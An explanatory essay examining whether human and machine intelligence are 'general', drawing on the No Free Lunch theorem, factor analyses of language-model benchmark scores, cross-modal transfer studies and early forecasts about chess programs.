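Even in an orderly world, a learner needs suitable examples. Lattimore and Hutter imagine the sixteen four-digit binary strings from 0000 to 1111, each labelled with its own first digit. A learner that always chooses the simplest rule that fits, and sees only the first eight strings, all labelled 0, would probably conclude that every label is 0 and get the other eight wrong. With examples chosen at random, it would very likely find the true rule. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that some learner can beat guessing when simpler problems are more likely, but they call that result "extremely weak" because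 the advantage may be tiny.

The theorem therefore rules out a learner that is better than all others on every possible problem, but not one that does well on nearly all the problems anyone cares about. LeCun is right that nothing can be *completely* general, but it doesn't follow that human intelligence "is not general at all", as he tells Manyika.

Goldfeder and colleagues' point that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems doesn't help the case either. A hundred yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, more than a million trillion trillion, and almost all of them are noise, with no pattern to learn. Failing to learn them is not a gap in anyone's intelligence. A person and Stockfish both score practically zero by this measure, so it doesn't capture the difference most people have in mind when they call only the person general.

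### An argument from limited resources

Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of energy. A system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at those. This is a separate, more practical argument, since every real system has limited energy.

The argument that no intelligence is general is strongest if tasks have nothing in common. If tasks overlap, one system can learn them all with less total effort than separate specialists. Suppose that learning a language from scratch takes 10 units of effort, and 6 of those go towards things that also apply to other languages. Ten specialists, each learning one language, would need 100 units in total. One system learning all ten would need 6 + 10 × 4 = 46, and could use the other 54 to get better at each language.

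Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure, but warn that it can do harm when the tasks compete for the same capacity inside a network. They think a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry would do worse on proteins than a specialist like AlphaFold, unless it developed specialised parts of its own. That exception weakens their case a good deal, because a single system with specialised parts could still be general on most accounts. The theorem can't settle how much real tasks have in common, which has to be found by experiment.

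### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

In reply to LeCun's podcast remarks, Demis Hassabis wrote on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted the practical lesson of the No Free Lunch theorem, that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, but he called human brains "extremely general". He argued that they could learn anything computable because they are approximately *Turing machines*, idealised computers with no limit on time or memory.

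Goldfeder and colleagues replied that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine. They argue that even if it is, its limited time, memory and attention leave most problems out of reach.

Those who argue that no intelligence is general have the stronger case on this point. A person with enough paper could carry out the steps of a chess program by hand, but if the program examined a million positions before moving, the person would need almost two years without sleep to make that move, at one position a minute. An ability that requires unlimited time is a poor guide to what anyone can do, and counting it as generality would make a cheap laptop as general as a person.

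Hassabis had another argument, which Goldfeder and colleagues don't address in their reply. He found it amazing that humans had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. These inventions are much harder to reconcile with the claim that people adapt well only "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". Goldfeder and colleagues could say that pilots reuse evolved skills such as vision and planning, which is surely true. But if the range includes everything that people can build out of those skills, it includes calculus and aviation, and "specialised" begins to mean much the same as Hassabis's "general".

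Much of the dispute is about words. LeCun told Manyika that "it's the word general that I just don't agree with", and that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. In an earlier talk in Paris, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" and said that Meta, then his employer, preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence". He and Hassabis both think people are general if the word means able to learn a very wide range of useful things, but not if it means able to solve every possible problem. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 both said the large language models of the time were not a path to human-level intelligence, although Hassabis believes AGI is possible within five years, according to The Decoder.

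Two factual disagreements would remain if everyone stopped using the word. The first is about how well people can learn tasks unlike anything in their evolutionary past. Researchers could test this by inventing tasks that have clear patterns but don't resemble anything people normally do, then comparing how fast people and learning programs master them. The second is about whether one system can match a collection of specialized systems with the same total resources. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the specialized systems to win, and the answer would affect how companies build AI.

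### Strange intelligence

Philosophers have also attacked the assumption that all minds belong on one scale. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) describe the usual picture as a line from narrow AI through human-level AGI to superintelligence. They think no such line exists, partly because any single score depends on how much weight each kind of task gets. GPT-5's total on the scorecard of Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, depended on those weights.

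Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. No finite thing can succeed everywhere. People do badly in the deep sea or at the centre of a star, and a language model does badly on a server in the desert with no power. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think calling the model unintelligent for this would be as unfair as a dolphin looking down on people who can't echolocate.

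They call typical human intelligence *familiar* and the intelligence of AI systems *strange*. A strange intelligence has superhuman abilities but also fails in ways that almost no person would, sometimes within the same field. They developed the idea from the philosopher Susan Schneider's account of "savant" systems, which exceed people in some respects and fall well short in others. If they are right, AI may never go through a stage of having roughly human strengths and weaknesses, and anyone waiting for that stage as a warning could miss the arrival of superintelligence.

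Their main example is the image classifier. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference but the classifier mislabels it. Critics, including Marcus, have taken such errors as a sign that these systems learn only superficially. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the altered images that people can't see. People also have blind spots, such as optical illusions, and nobody treats these as proof that they lack general intelligence.

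Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that neither one bizarre failure nor one good result, such as a high IQ score, can settle whether a system is generally intelligent. That is sound advice, but a single failure can still refute a claim that a system does every task in some range. The number of failures also matters. A system that fails 40 out of 100 varied everyday tasks is less general than one that fails five, however strange the pattern of its errors.

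Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat generality as a matter of degree, and they say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. An examiner could rank Stockfish above a person only by giving chess more weight than everything else the person can do combined. The comparison between a person and a recent language model depends much more on the weights, because each can do many things the other can't.

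The best reply to LeCun is that generality comes in degrees. No vehicle can cross every surface, but a jeep can go to many more places than a tram. Similarly, people and chimpanzees both fall far short of solving every possible problem, yet only people have learned to prove theorems and fly to the Moon. That difference is just as large, and still needs explaining, even if no one is perfectly general.

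Whether a single scale can capture such differences depends partly on how closely abilities correlate. Chilson and Schwitzgebel believe the correlations are weak between species and to some extent within them, so a single number would lose most of the information. If the same systems did best on every kind of task, almost any weighting of the tasks would rank them in the same order.

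## Does one common ability lie behind scores on different tests?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others that seemed to have little in common with it. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in many countries. People with better verbal skills, for example, also tend to have better memories and stronger spatial skills. Scores on two such tests typically have a correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise exactly in step.

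Psychologists call this pattern general intelligence. "General" refers to how scores vary together across people, not to how many things any one person can do. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single general factor, known as *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance (the spread) in people's scores. Independently designed sets of tests yield nearly the same factor, with correlations above 0.95, and *g* also predicts education, job performance and health.

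### Extracting a factor from three tests

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) looked for a similar factor in the scores of 591 language models. Their tests included HellaSwag, which involves predicting what is most likely to happen next in an everyday scene; GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems; and a test combining questions on statistics, algebra and econometrics.

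| | HellaSwag | GSM8K | Statistics and algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HellaSwag** | 1 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| **GSM8K** | 0.58 | 1 | 0.80 |
| **Statistics and algebra** | 0.61 | 0.80 | 1 |

The first step is to rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 3. The *first principal component* is the weighted combination of the tests that captures as much of that total as possible.

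To find the weights, we first count the tests equally and add up each row, which gives 2.19, 2.38 and 2.41. HellaSwag has the lowest total because it correlates least with the others. We then use these totals as weights, multiply each correlation by its column's weight, and add up the rows again. After a few rounds of this, the weights settle at a ratio of about 0.89 to 0.99 to 1, and each further round multiplies all of them by 2.33. That multiplier is the variance the component captures, so the component's share of the total variance is 2.33 ÷ 3, or about 78%.

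The share of variance that the first component explains depends on the number of tests. With three uncorrelated tests, it is still 33%. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the share is 67% with three tests, 60% with five and 54% with twelve. A high share from a handful of benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence of a common ability than the same share from dozens.

### One pattern, several possible causes

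Krakauer separates *psychometric g*, the statistical pattern, from *psychological g*, a single capacity that causes it. Spearman believed in such a cause and called it "mental energy". Others have suggested that the cause is the brain's speed or efficiency. But a factor can summarise scores without causing them, just as a price index summarises prices without setting them.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that scores on different tests could correlate without a common ability behind them. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent processes and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Two tests will share about 25 processes, half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. That is close to the usual correlation in real people.

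According to *mutualism*, a more recent theory, abilities start out separate and help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary reads more easily, and reading teaches the child more words and more about other subjects. *Process overlap theory* is closer to Thomson's account, but gives a special role to a few processes that most tests require, such as keeping one's attention on the problem. All these theories predict positive correlations, so finding a strong factor doesn't show which is right.

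### What the studies of language models found

The correlations between Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests were all positive and averaged 0.73. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. This is higher than usual for people, perhaps partly because models don't get tired or distracted. Human scores on purely verbal tests are a fairer comparison, but they still correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

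The twelve tests were not very varied. Nine of them used questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams. Scores on the three tests of specialist knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so all three together gave little more information than any one of them. None of the twelve tested vision, short-term memory or speed.

Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" because they could not tell whether it was intelligence or achievement. As in Chollet's argument about skill, a model could do well on all the tests because its training data included a lot about each subject.

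Most later studies also found one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. It treats this as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) concludes that a popular public leaderboard ranks models on one characteristic, "something resembling general intelligence".

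*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, used a more varied set of benchmarks, including operating a computer, understanding video and doing research-level mathematics. The first component captured only about half the variance, much as *g* does in people. This suggests that the higher figures elsewhere are partly due to narrower sets of tests. A much weaker second component separated models good at using computers and doing office tasks from models better at vision and advanced maths. Anthropic's Claude models were at one end, hence the name "Claudiness".

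In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, including understanding long documents, following instructions and graduate-level reasoning. Tasks that looked alike sometimes belonged to different factors. For instance, a trivia quiz was grouped with understanding long documents, while a set of difficult science questions was grouped with graduate-level reasoning.

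Finding eight factors need not contradict the studies that found one. Maimon and colleagues kept enough factors to cover 85% of the variance and assumed that the underlying skills were uncorrelated. Their method is meant to give a useful description of each model's strengths, and they don't claim that eight is the only correct number. One factor may be enough for a rough ranking, but someone choosing a model to summarise contracts would learn more from eight.

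### Whether the factor is getting weaker

Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the model-benchmark pairs had no score. For the 19 models with scores on each of five major benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. He then divided the models by release date and used four benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school maths, competition maths and programming.

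| Release period | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. The 64% for this period comes from only four models, too few to show that reasoning models broke up the general factor. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models in the previous period to remove any real relationship, the first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty. Chance would produce such a figure more easily with four models, and Krakauer acknowledges that he cannot test it.

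Krakauer has better evidence for an earlier decline. On the five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, the share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third. He attributes this to companies beginning to specialise their models, and argues that the periods were too short for general progress to explain the difference. But the second period lasted about a year, twice as long as the third, and scores on the competition maths benchmark were rising by 34 percentage points a year. Some of the 92% may therefore come from newer models being better at everything.

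Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. He interpreted this as a trade-off in which models gain one ability at the expense of another, but the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights, so each model's five remainders must add up to almost zero. If one is high, the others must be low on average. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25.

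Scores on competition maths and graduate-level science were still correlated after the subtraction, as were scores on school maths and programming. This suggests two smaller groups of abilities beneath the general factor, although 19 models are too few to be confident.

### Newer, larger and trained on the same text

Psychologists usually compare people of about the same age. If they pooled children from five to fifteen, nearly every skill would correlate with every other because older children are better at most things. Even shoe size would correlate with vocabulary. Studies of language models often pool systems released years apart, so their test scores may correlate partly because newer models are better at most things.

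Epoch AI compared how benchmarks ranked models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warned that a wide spread of release dates pushes such figures up. Suppose four models released in 2023 each score 30 or 40 in maths and 30 or 40 in history, with one model for each combination. Four more released in 2025 show the same pattern at 70 and 80. Maths and history scores are unrelated within each year, but across all eight models they correlate at 0.94.

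Krakauer corrected for this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing only how far each model was above or below the line. The first component's share of the variance across the five benchmarks dropped from 90% to 77%, but every correlation remained positive, so the factor isn't simply a result of mixing old and new models.

Model size could explain part of what remains, since companies often release large and small models on the same day. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in leaderboard data is largely a stand-in for the number of *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In his statistical model, size affects several capabilities, which in turn affect the scores. This fitted the data better than an ordinary factor model, and the dominant factor disappeared.

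If a model's size raises all its scores, size is a common cause of them, but it is a design choice rather than an ability. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters had a correlation of 0.54 with the general factor, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. Most of the improvement with size came below about 10 billion parameters.

Other causes of scores rising together are harder to separate out. Companies train their models on much of the same internet text, so a model that has learned more from it may know more about both medicine and law. Companies also know which benchmarks their customers and rivals look at. A company that prepares carefully for ten of them will raise all ten scores together, even if each improvement took separate work.

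### A strong factor among uneven models

A factor describes how scores vary across a population, so it cannot show how evenly one system's abilities are spread. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 in reading and 5, 10 and 15 in vision. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, and a single factor explains all the variance, even though every model does well in reading and poorly in vision.

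A weakness that all models share doesn't appear in the general factor. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories. If every model in a study scored zero on such a test, the scores would not vary, so they could not correlate with scores on any other test. The remaining tests could still yield a very strong general factor.

Hernández-Orallo (2018) points out in *I.G.* that a model's score on the factor can hide a complete failure on some tasks, just as the scorecard's total can.

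He shows that a population of general agents produces positive correlations between tasks, but that finding such correlations doesn't prove the agents are general. Suppose that every agent can do all tasks up to some level of difficulty and none above it. A stronger agent can then do everything a weaker one can, so no two tasks that distinguish between the agents can be negatively correlated.

### One method or a collection

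*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, asks whether general intelligence is one compact method or an ensemble of narrow ones. A compact method would work efficiently on most real problems without being assembled from specialised parts. If it got better at predicting the weather, it would also get better at predicting share prices, whereas an ensemble would have to learn to predict share prices separately.

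The essay tentatively concludes that people are closer to an ensemble. Damage to one part of the brain can leave someone unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects, and a very rare condition has the opposite effect. The ability to recognise faces also becomes more specialised with experience. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but nine-month-olds are better with human faces. However, people born blind use the visual part of the brain for other tasks, such as reading Braille, which suggests that it learns in quite flexible ways.

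A reader proposed a third possibility, that a general process creates specialised skills. Practising chess might then do little for someone's piano playing, but improving the process would make both chess and piano easier to learn. This seems the most plausible account of people, because it explains why they can learn so many new skills and why each skill still takes practice.

Correlations between test scores can't show which of these accounts is right. With a compact method, scores correlate because every test measures the same thing. An ensemble can produce the same correlations if tests share some of its parts, as in Thomson's theory, or if developers improve all the parts at once. Epoch AI makes a similar point about AI companies. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability controls performance on very different tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent"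 world, each ability needs separate work, but companies do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming and computer use, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. But Claudiness is a weak effect in the data, and some shared ability could still exist alongside the specialised work.

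Among the models in these studies, those that did well in one subject usually did well in others, so a buyer can use a few benchmark results to make a reasonable guess about performance on similar tests. The guess is less reliable for tasks unlike those in the studies, or for models developed differently.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that no developer has prepared for and checking whether the general factor predicts their scores. But outsiders rarely know what was in the training data. Comparing otherwise similar models trained with and without one subject would provide much better evidence of a shared ability than another set of correlations.

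## Does an operation learned on one kind of input work on others?

A model that has learned to solve maths problems from text may not be able to solve the same problems from a photograph or a recording. The operations account depends on whether operations transfer between kinds of input, because a model with shared parts can cover the combinations of operation and input with far less learning than one that needs a separate skill for each. Correlations between benchmark scores don't settle whether this transfer happens, and researchers can learn more by giving one model the same problem in several forms and comparing its answers.

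### How a picture enters a language model

Most multimodal models are language models with extra encoders attached. A question about a photograph goes through four steps:

1. The software splits the text of the question into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a *vector*, a long list of numbers.
2. It cuts the photograph into small patches. A vision encoder turns these into vectors, and a further component converts them to the format the language model uses. A sound encoder does the same job for a recording.
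3. All the vectors enter the language model in one sequence and pass through the same layers, which repeatedly update them using information from one another.
4. The model uses the last vector in the sequence to choose the next word of its answer.

A photograph of three apples and the words "three apples" therefore go through the same layers. This makes a shared counting procedure possible but doesn't guarantee one. Training could produce one procedure for vectors from text and a separate one, in the same layers, for vectors from pictures.

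If a model uses a single procedure for text and pictures, it should do about equally well with both once it has read the input correctly, and it should tend to make the same mistakes. New skills learned from text should also improve its work with pictures. If it uses two procedures, it could do very well with text but fail with pictures, even when it can describe them perfectly.

### Chess boards, molecules and sheet music

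*IsoBench* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), an early test of this kind, has 1,887 problems in maths, science, graph algorithms and chess, each with a picture and at least one text version containing the same information. Claude 3 Opus scored 28.7 percentage points lower with pictures than with text, GPT-4 Turbo 18.7 points lower and Gemini Pro 14.9 points lower.

One task was to count the points where a line on a chart changes direction. GPT-4 Turbo was right 96.1% of the time when given the code for the line, but only 5.9% of the time when given the chart, far below the 50% it could have got by guessing. Fu and colleagues thought vision encoders summarise pictures too coarsely for such work. They also noticed that the models gave shorter answers to questions with pictures, and sometimes skipped the reasoning.

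*SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on 3,200 four-option questions, using pairs of notations that experts already work with, such as sheet music and a letter notation for tunes. GPT-5 scored 80.4% with text and 63.2% with pictures, but the gap depended heavily on the subject.

| Subject | GPT-5 with text | GPT-5 with pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Chemistry | 91.0% | 75.8% |
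| Graph theory | 79.1% | 68.4% |
| Music | 80.6% | 34.3% |

Tang and colleagues attribute much of this to perception. In diagrams of dots joined by lines, models reported connections that didn't exist when the edge of an image patch fell near a point where two lines crossed. Text can also cause errors, because the software may turn two neighbouring pawns, written "PP", into a single token. However, separating the pawns made almost no difference to the one model they tested, perhaps because it had never been trained on text split that way.

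They also checked how often a model gave the same answer to both versions of a question. Two unrelated systems would sometimes agree by luck. If one is right with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options, they agree with probability

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) / 3.

For GPT-5's two scores, the agreement expected by chance is 53% and the highest possible is 83%. GPT-5's actual agreement was 63%, about a third of the way from chance to the maximum. Even that may overstate its consistency, since some questions are easier than others in any notation, which would make unrelated systems agree more often than chance predicts.

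Low agreement can mean that the skills are separate, or that the encoder misread the diagram and gave a shared procedure the wrong input. Researchers have to test perception and reasoning separately to tell which explanation is right.

### Misreading a picture or failing to reason about it

In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the words in 1,516 exam questions, such as "cards" or "gas tank", with pictures of those things. All 42 models they tested did worse, by 4.2 to 47.4 points and by 19.6 on average. They then gave nine of the models a third version, in which each picture showed the printed word instead of the object. This version still uses the vision encoder, but the model has to read a word rather than recognize an object.

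| Model | Plain text | Pictures of words | Pictures of things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0% | 97.6% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5% | 91.7% | 88.4% |
| InternVL3-1B | 50.2% | 29.7% | 28.4% |

The three stronger models lose less than a point when the words are shown as images, so they reason almost as well when the input comes through the vision encoder. Most of their loss comes from recognising objects. InternVL3-1B, a very small model, loses nearly all of its score when it has to read from an image.

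The remaining gap for the strong models is probably somewhat exaggerated. Two people who tried to identify a sample of the pictures, with four options for each, got 8% and 11% of them wrong. Questions contained 4.6 pictures on average, so if the errors were spread evenly, at least a third of the questions would include a picture that a person would misidentify. Hua and colleagues also kept only questions that another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, could answer from text, but didn't require it to answer them from the pictures, which biases the comparison in favour of text.

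A model can also read a problem correctly and then answer without working it out. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on several benchmarks with the text turned into images. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of the school maths problems in GSM8K as text but only 30.7% as images. When the researchers had it transcribe each image first, then gave it the transcript as a new question, it solved 94.8%. It could evidently read the problems and solve them, but it usually failed to do both in one go. Its answers averaged 618 characters for text and 32 for images, which left little room for arithmetic.

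Sun and colleagues then trained the model on its own worked solutions to text problems, paired with images of those problems. Its score on images rose to 92.7%, although they left the vision encoder unchanged. They trained a second model, InternVL3-8B, the same way on maths alone, and its score on images of general exam questions rose from 33.9% to 68.0%. New maths skills wouldn't explain that improvement. The training seems mainly to have taught the models to use their existing reasoning when the question comes as an image.

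The largest model in that study, GPT-5.2, had no such gap on the maths problems, scoring 95.8% with text and 96.5% with images. But it did much worse with screenshots of Wikipedia pages than with their text, and much better with images of pages from scientific papers than with the text of those pages. *VisTIRA* (2026) found a 6-point gap for the older GPT-5 on 5,000 maths problems. A model that does well on one kind of image may therefore not do well on another.

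Even when a model reads the text in an image correctly, it can answer the same question differently depending on whether it appears as text or as an image. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on questions presented as text, as images and as a mixture, and counted only questions whose images the model had transcribed perfectly. GPT-5-mini, the most consistent model, gave the same answer to all three versions 90.7% of the time, and the least consistent did so 6.6% of the time. GPT-5-mini's figure fell to 67.6% in a harder test that included ten versions of each image with different fonts, colours and resolutions. Some of the inconsistency therefore probably comes from sensitivity to how a question looks, and a fair comparison would also check how often a model changes its answer when the text is reworded.

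The best evidence that a model doesn't use all the same operations for text and pictures comes from training experiments. Hua and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL-7B extra training on text alone, and the gap between its scores on text and pictures grew from 23.2 to 26.8 points. When they replaced some of the words in the same training material with pictures, the gap shrank to 16.7 points. If the model used all the same operations for both, training on text should have helped about as much with pictures.

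### Reasoning from speech

Voice assistants have scored far below text models on reasoning tasks. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 voice systems on 2,931 tasks adapted for voice from existing benchmark questions. On competition maths, OpenAI's GPT-realtime scored 6.1%, while GPT-5, working from text, scored 74.8%.

GPT-realtime and GPT-5 are different models, so we can't attribute the gap of almost 69 points to speech alone. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that the main problem is speed. A voice assistant has to start talking almost at once and can't take back what it has said, while a text model can work through several approaches before it answers.

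Comparisons within one model show a much smaller gap between speech and text. *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested two smaller models, Qwen and Phi-4, on spoken and written versions of the same reasoning tasks. Most of the difference came from one task, "web of lies", in which each person says whether another is lying and the model must work out who is telling the truth. Phi-4 got up to 91.6% right in text, but both models did no better than chance in speech. Without that task, Phi-4's overall gap fell from 13.1 points to 3.9, and Qwen did slightly better with speech than with text.

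The models could presumably hear the questions, since they did well on the other spoken tasks. They seem to have failed to track who had said what. Instructions to list the people first raised Phi-4's score on the spoken version by 24.4 points and Qwen's by 16.4, but both remained well below their text scores.

*Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) found that all four models it tested scored lower on speech than on matching text. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the gap on one set of reasoning tasks was 12.8 points. Transcribing the speech and giving a language model the transcript recovered 7.5 of those points but lowered scores on a test of general knowledge. When the answer depended partly on how something sounded, scores were much higher for speech than for text.

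Another test is to swap the formats of the question and the answer. A model that can pick the right picture for a sentence should also be able to pick the right sentence for a picture. *XModBench* (2025) ran this test with text, pictures and audio, and found that models often did better in one direction than the other and did worst with audio.

### One network for 604 tasks

DeepMind's Gato was an early attempt to put very different skills into one network. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained it on 604 tasks, including playing video games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. They turned everything, from words to arm movements, into a single stream of tokens and used the same weights for every task.

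This shows that one network can hold hundreds of skills, but not that any skill helped with another. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024) introduced a similar system and stated that, to its authors' knowledge, no work had demonstrated transfer between domains in such agents.

Robot tasks are a more modest test of transfer because they have more in common. RoboCat, a successor to Gato, learned 253 tasks on two simulated and three real kinds of robot, according to *RoboCat* (2023). Its developers taught it new real-world tasks with between 100 and 1,000 human demonstrations each. To measure transfer, one would compare it with a network trained only on those demonstrations. If both did equally well, the other tasks had contributed nothing. If RoboCat did clearly better, that would be evidence of transfer between kinds of handling, but little evidence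 about whether reading helps a robot stack blocks.

### Looking inside the network

Van Sprang and colleagues examined the vectors directly and found that the text and image versions of a question produced more similar vectors than two unrelated questions did. Models with a larger difference also answered more consistently. These results fit the idea of a shared representation, but similar vectors could be a by-product of good training rather than the cause of consistent answers.

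To find a cause, researchers have to change the vectors and observe the effect. Cho and Park (2026) did this in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* with three models that accept both sound and pictures. They used multiple-choice questions that presented each item both as a recording and as a picture, and trained a simple classifier to predict the model's choice from the vector the model used to produce its answer. In the final layer, three of that vector's many dimensions were enough to recover the choice at least 93.7% of the time for both sounds and pictures.

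They then altered those three dimensions. When they did this for only the picture or only the sound, the model gave different answers to the two versions of items it had previously answered the same way. When they made the same alteration to both, the two answers mostly still agreed. The same few dimensions therefore control the answer whether the question comes as a picture or a sound.

That is good evidence that the model represents answers in a shared way, but it has to answer with a letter from A to D in either case, so two separate procedures could both end in the same representation. Evidence of a shared operation would have to come from earlier in the process. For example, researchers could find the part of the network that compares two quantities in text, disable it and check whether comparisons of pictures fail too.

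Cho and Park also found two other dimensions that predicted whether the sound and the picture would get different answers, but altering them changed almost nothing. Information can be present in a network without affecting what it does, which is a good reason to be cautious about correlations like the one van Sprang and colleagues report.

### How much is shared, and what would refute it

The best models of early 2026 appear to use much of the same reasoning for text and clear images of text. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 lose less than a point when key words are shown as images, and two separately learned sets of skills would be unlikely to work equally well. The evidence is weaker for diagrams and sheet music, because models perceive them poorly, which makes their reasoning hard to assess. It is also weaker for speech, because most comparisons within a single model have used small models.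 Sharing between language and robot control remains largely unproven. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 are newer than any model in these tests and may do better.

Refuting the claim that an operation is shared would require a model that describes the input correctly, solves the problem from its own description, and still fails on the original input when told to reason at the same length. A large gap in accuracy alone would not be enough. Qwen3-VL-8B met the first two conditions on school maths, but a little training removed the failure. The spoken "web of lies" task comes closer to refuting the claim, because listing the people closed only part of the gap.

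A more decisive experiment would use text alone to teach a model an invented operation, such as a new rule for ranking shapes, and then test the model on pictures and recordings that it can describe accurately. If it scored 95% on text but no better than chance on pictures and recordings, it would have learned to perform the operation only on text, even though it accepts other kinds of input.

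## Tasks once thought to need general intelligence

Whether one ability serves many tasks also affects what we should expect of tasks that no machine has mastered yet. Someone in 1960 who believed that all hard tasks draw on one central ability would have expected the first machine to beat the world chess champion to be good at much else. But a person who equated generality with breadth would have had no reason to expect that, because a narrow system could master any single task. On the learning account, a narrow system would suffice if its developers could give it enough skill through practice or built-in knowledge.

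If a narrow system masters a task that supposedly needed general intelligence, the central-ability forecast was wrong about that task. We learn much less when a general system masters it, because its success doesn't show that the task needs general intelligence.

### Chess

In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". *On the Measure of Intelligence* recounts that Newell still had high hopes for chess in 1973. He pointed to studies showing that chess players use planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, so a machine that mastered chess would presumably need them too.

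In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program made only for chess would ever beat everyone. Programs that could do so would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and might turn down a game because they would rather talk about poetry.

According to *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of its chess computer, the machine lost its first match against Garry Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996. IBM then hired more grandmasters as advisers and improved how the program evaluated positions, and Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5–2.5 in May 1997.

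It could examine 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in the roughly three minutes it had for each move. If a player has about 30 possible moves each turn, that is enough to check every line of play seven moves deep, counting each player's moves separately, since 30⁷ is about 22 billion. *Alpha-beta pruning* lets a program look further. Once the program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies to that move. In the best case, this reduces the number of positions it must examine to about the square root, so it can search fourteen moves deep in the same time.

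Newell, Shaw and Simon had good reason not to expect this. Even in 1962, a chess program from MIT examined only 1,100 positions a second, so programs had to be very selective about which positions they examined, as people are. Deep Blue was about 180,000 times as fast, and it used much of that speed in place of the judgement a person relies on.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reread Hofstadter's forecast after the 1996 match. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, he called it "thoroughly disproved" because Deep Blue could already beat almost anyone, even though it had lost to Kasparov. Still, Deep Blue could not have answered questions about what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Davis thought Hofstadter was right on a deeper point, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out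 where the program was weak, which Deep Blue could not do to him. A year later, that ability was no longer enough for Kasparov to win at chess, though it remained useful for almost everything else he did.

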